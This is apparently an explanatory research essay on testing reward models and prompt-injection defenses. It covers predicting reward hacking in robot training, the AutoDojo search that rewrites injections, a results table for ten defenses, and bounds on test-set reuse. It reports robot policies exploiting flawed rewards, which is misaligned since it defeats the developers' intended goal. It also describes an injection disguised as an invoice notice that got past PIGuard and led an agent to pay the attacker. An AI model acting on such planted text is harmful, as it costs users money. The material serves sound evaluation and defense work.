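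Which scores to compare depends on the task. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mostly took the place of correct stacks. The researchers therefore compared the average score of decoy stacks with that of correct stacks. In one arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the researchers predicted no increase, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

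The predictions were right in all nine sets of training runs, but these aren't nine independent successes. The researchers made two of the predictions after training, and two others concerned a reward they had repaired to pass the test. They also had to work out for each task which attempts a failure would replace, and a wrong choice could reverse the prediction.

In a larger set of experiments, training could only choose among fixed options, such as 24 noise sequences for the drawer robot. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the drawer settings with Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-drawer attempts and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change. Robometer's ability to separate successes from wrong-drawer attempts had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change. The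 same attempts and scores can therefore predict the change well or barely at all, depending on what the developer calculates from them.

The test also helped the researchers choose a repair. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points. Wrong-drawer attempts rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original reward.

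This approach works only for failures that somebody has thought to label and that occur often enough to measure. Comparing averages is also exact only under weak optimization. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most, so a failure with a mediocre average score could still dominate if a few examples of it score extremely well. Luo and colleagues tested full training on only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward.

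### Writing new attacks for each defense

For safety filters, the corresponding test has to search for attacks. *AutoDojo* automates this for prompt injection. It starts with a goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and a place where the attacker can put text, such as a bill that the agent will read. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the five most successful injections so far, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. The benchmark inserts the injection, runs the agent on several user requests that lead it to read the same document, and counts the successes. Gemini isn't told which defense is present or how the agent reasoned.

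One example shows why a new injection can succeed where a fixed one fails. The fixed attack put an "important message" to the AI assistant in a bill, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The search rewrote the bill to look like an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent paid the attacker.

The table gives results for ten defenses on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Six of them work on the text the agent reads: Reminder, Spotlighting, the classifiers PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard, and DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspected injections. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to actions that fit the user's request. ROPE and CaMeL track where the details of each action came from.

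| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | New attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
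| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard tied for first under the fixed attack but came sixth under the new ones. The four defenses that limit the agent's actions did best, although CaMeL also kept the agent from completing most ordinary tasks.

In several rows, the new attacks did worse than the fixed one. The search starts from existing attacks, so it could have matched them by returning the best one unchanged. The researchers didn't allow this because they wanted to measure what newly written injections add. A blunt command often works best when a defense is weak, while the new injections tend to be subtler. But a real attacker can try both, so a developer should take the more successful attack for each target and report the combined rate, which is at least as high as the rate in either column.

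The search also seems far from exhaustive. Against PIGuard, its success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacker more information, including PIGuard's internal scores, lowered the rate from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. A perfect search could not do worse with more information, so the drop is due to a weakness in the search.

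The figures come from 389 combinations of user tasks and attack goals, without repeated runs to measure chance variation. They also depend on the mix of tasks. Against PIGuard, new attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list, and in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything. Only 24 of the 389 cases left the choice to a document, so a company whose users often delegate this way should expect a higher rate than the table shows.

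### How a held-back test wears out

A developer who follows these protocols will use the same reference scores many times to compare reward models, choose a stopping point and check repairs. Repeated use makes a lucky result more likely. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one color of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual significance test by chance.

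Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on the resulting exaggeration. If each result has noise with standard deviation σ and light tails, the result that somebody chooses to report is too high on average by at most

σ · √(2I)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the noise and the choice. It measures how much the choice depends on luck. If the developer decides beforehand which result to report, I is zero and there is no exaggeration. If the developer reports the highest of m results that differ only by independent noise, I is log m. For 100 reward models tested on 2,000 pairs, σ is at most about 1.1 percentage points, so the winner's accuracy is too high by at most 3.4 points on average.

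This bound has the same form as the one by Aouad and colleagues, with mutual information in place of KL divergence. It helps explain why choosing among whole models is much safer than searching over outputs. Suppose a single judgment has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 1,000 outputs could be overrated by up to 3.7 points on average. For the best of 1,000 models, each scored by its average over 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.037 points, because averaging makes the noise 100 times smaller. The formula doesn't apply to heavy-tailed noise, for which *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures.

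Choosing among models also has the advantage that the test questions stay the same. If a scorer misjudges a kind of output that appears once in 1,000 outputs, that kind remains rare in the test whichever model is chosen, whereas a search over outputs can make it common.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the one with the highest score selects less for luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 62%.

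Test scores can be more misleading when developers use earlier results to design new models. For k models and n test examples, Mania and colleagues put the possible error at around √(log k / n) if the models are fixed in advance, but √(k / n) for a simple adaptive strategy. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these are about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. For example, someone could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that happened to score above chance and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score well on that test but no better than chance on a new one.

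Years of reusing the same test sets have done surprisingly little harm in image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old tests corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If developers had mainly fitted their models to the old tests, later improvements should have been smaller on the new ones. The researchers think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, but they can't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

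Competitions provide similar evidence. On Kaggle, competitors see their scores on a public test set, but scores on a private set that they can't query decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, with typical effects below one percentage point even among the top submissions. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings by their test scores. This inflated the results, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

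Small tests become unreliable faster with repeated use. Roelofs and colleagues' clearest outliers included a competition with 90 public test examples and one with data from seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also highlights competitions with large gaps between public and private scores. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 developers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the ARC Prize, an AI competition. If those scores came from systems fixed in advance, Russo and Zou's bound would put the average inflation of the top score at no more than 21 points. The actual inflation is probably much lower because the systems resemble one another, but a private test of this size still can't reliably rank close competitors.

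*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how a held-back set can be reused more times if less is revealed about it. The method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-back data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they aren't, the analyst gets the held-back result with random noise added. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-back set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

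Developers can apply the same idea to a training run. Suppose a separate team checks 20 checkpoints against the reference and tells the developer only when to stop. There are 21 possible outcomes, including never stopping early, so the mutual information is at most log 21, or 3.0 nats. With a standard error of 0.09, the reported quality would be too high by at most 0.22 on average. If the developer instead saw every score and adjusted the training each time, there would be far more possible outcomes. And if the reference scores became the training reward, training would again search over individual outputs, and the reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle would no longer apply.

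### Objections to testing this way

The most serious objection is that the reference is usually another imperfect scorer, which may share the proxy's flaws. A program that checks the result directly is better where one exists, as in the drawer task. Otherwise, people can judge a small part of the sample. Rating one selected answer for each of 128 prompts at seven values of n, from 1 to 8,192, takes 896 ratings, which a company about to start a large training run can afford. People can be fooled too, especially by answers they can't check. A falling reference score is therefore a good reason to stop, but a rising one is weaker evidence that the outputs are improving.

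Failed attacks may only show that the search was weak. Developers can partly check this by running the same search on a system they know to be vulnerable. In *AutoDojo*, new attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 1.8% of cases without a defense and 0.8% with PIGuard. This reveals almost nothing about PIGuard, because the search could hardly break the unprotected model either. For reward models, a developer could plant a known bias, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether the protocol detects it. A search that passes such a check isn't useless, but a better one might still succeed where it fails.

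Once an optimizer is public, developers may also train against it until it stops working. *AutoDojo* is harder to beat this way than a fixed list of attacks because it can run its search again on the improved defense. But a defense could still learn to resist one style of search and remain vulnerable to others, as happened in the pilot experiment by He and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore keep some attack methods private and replace them from time to time, because they become less informative with repeated use, as held-back test questions do.

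The protocol above is expensive because it requires about a million answers, or roughly half a billion tokens if each answer has 500. A developer can save money by first scoring a few hundred outputs for known failures, as Luo and colleagues did, and rejecting reward models that favor those failures. The developer can reuse the same million answers for all the remaining reward models, but people will have to rate the answers each model selects separately. Only the best one or two reward models then need a training run.
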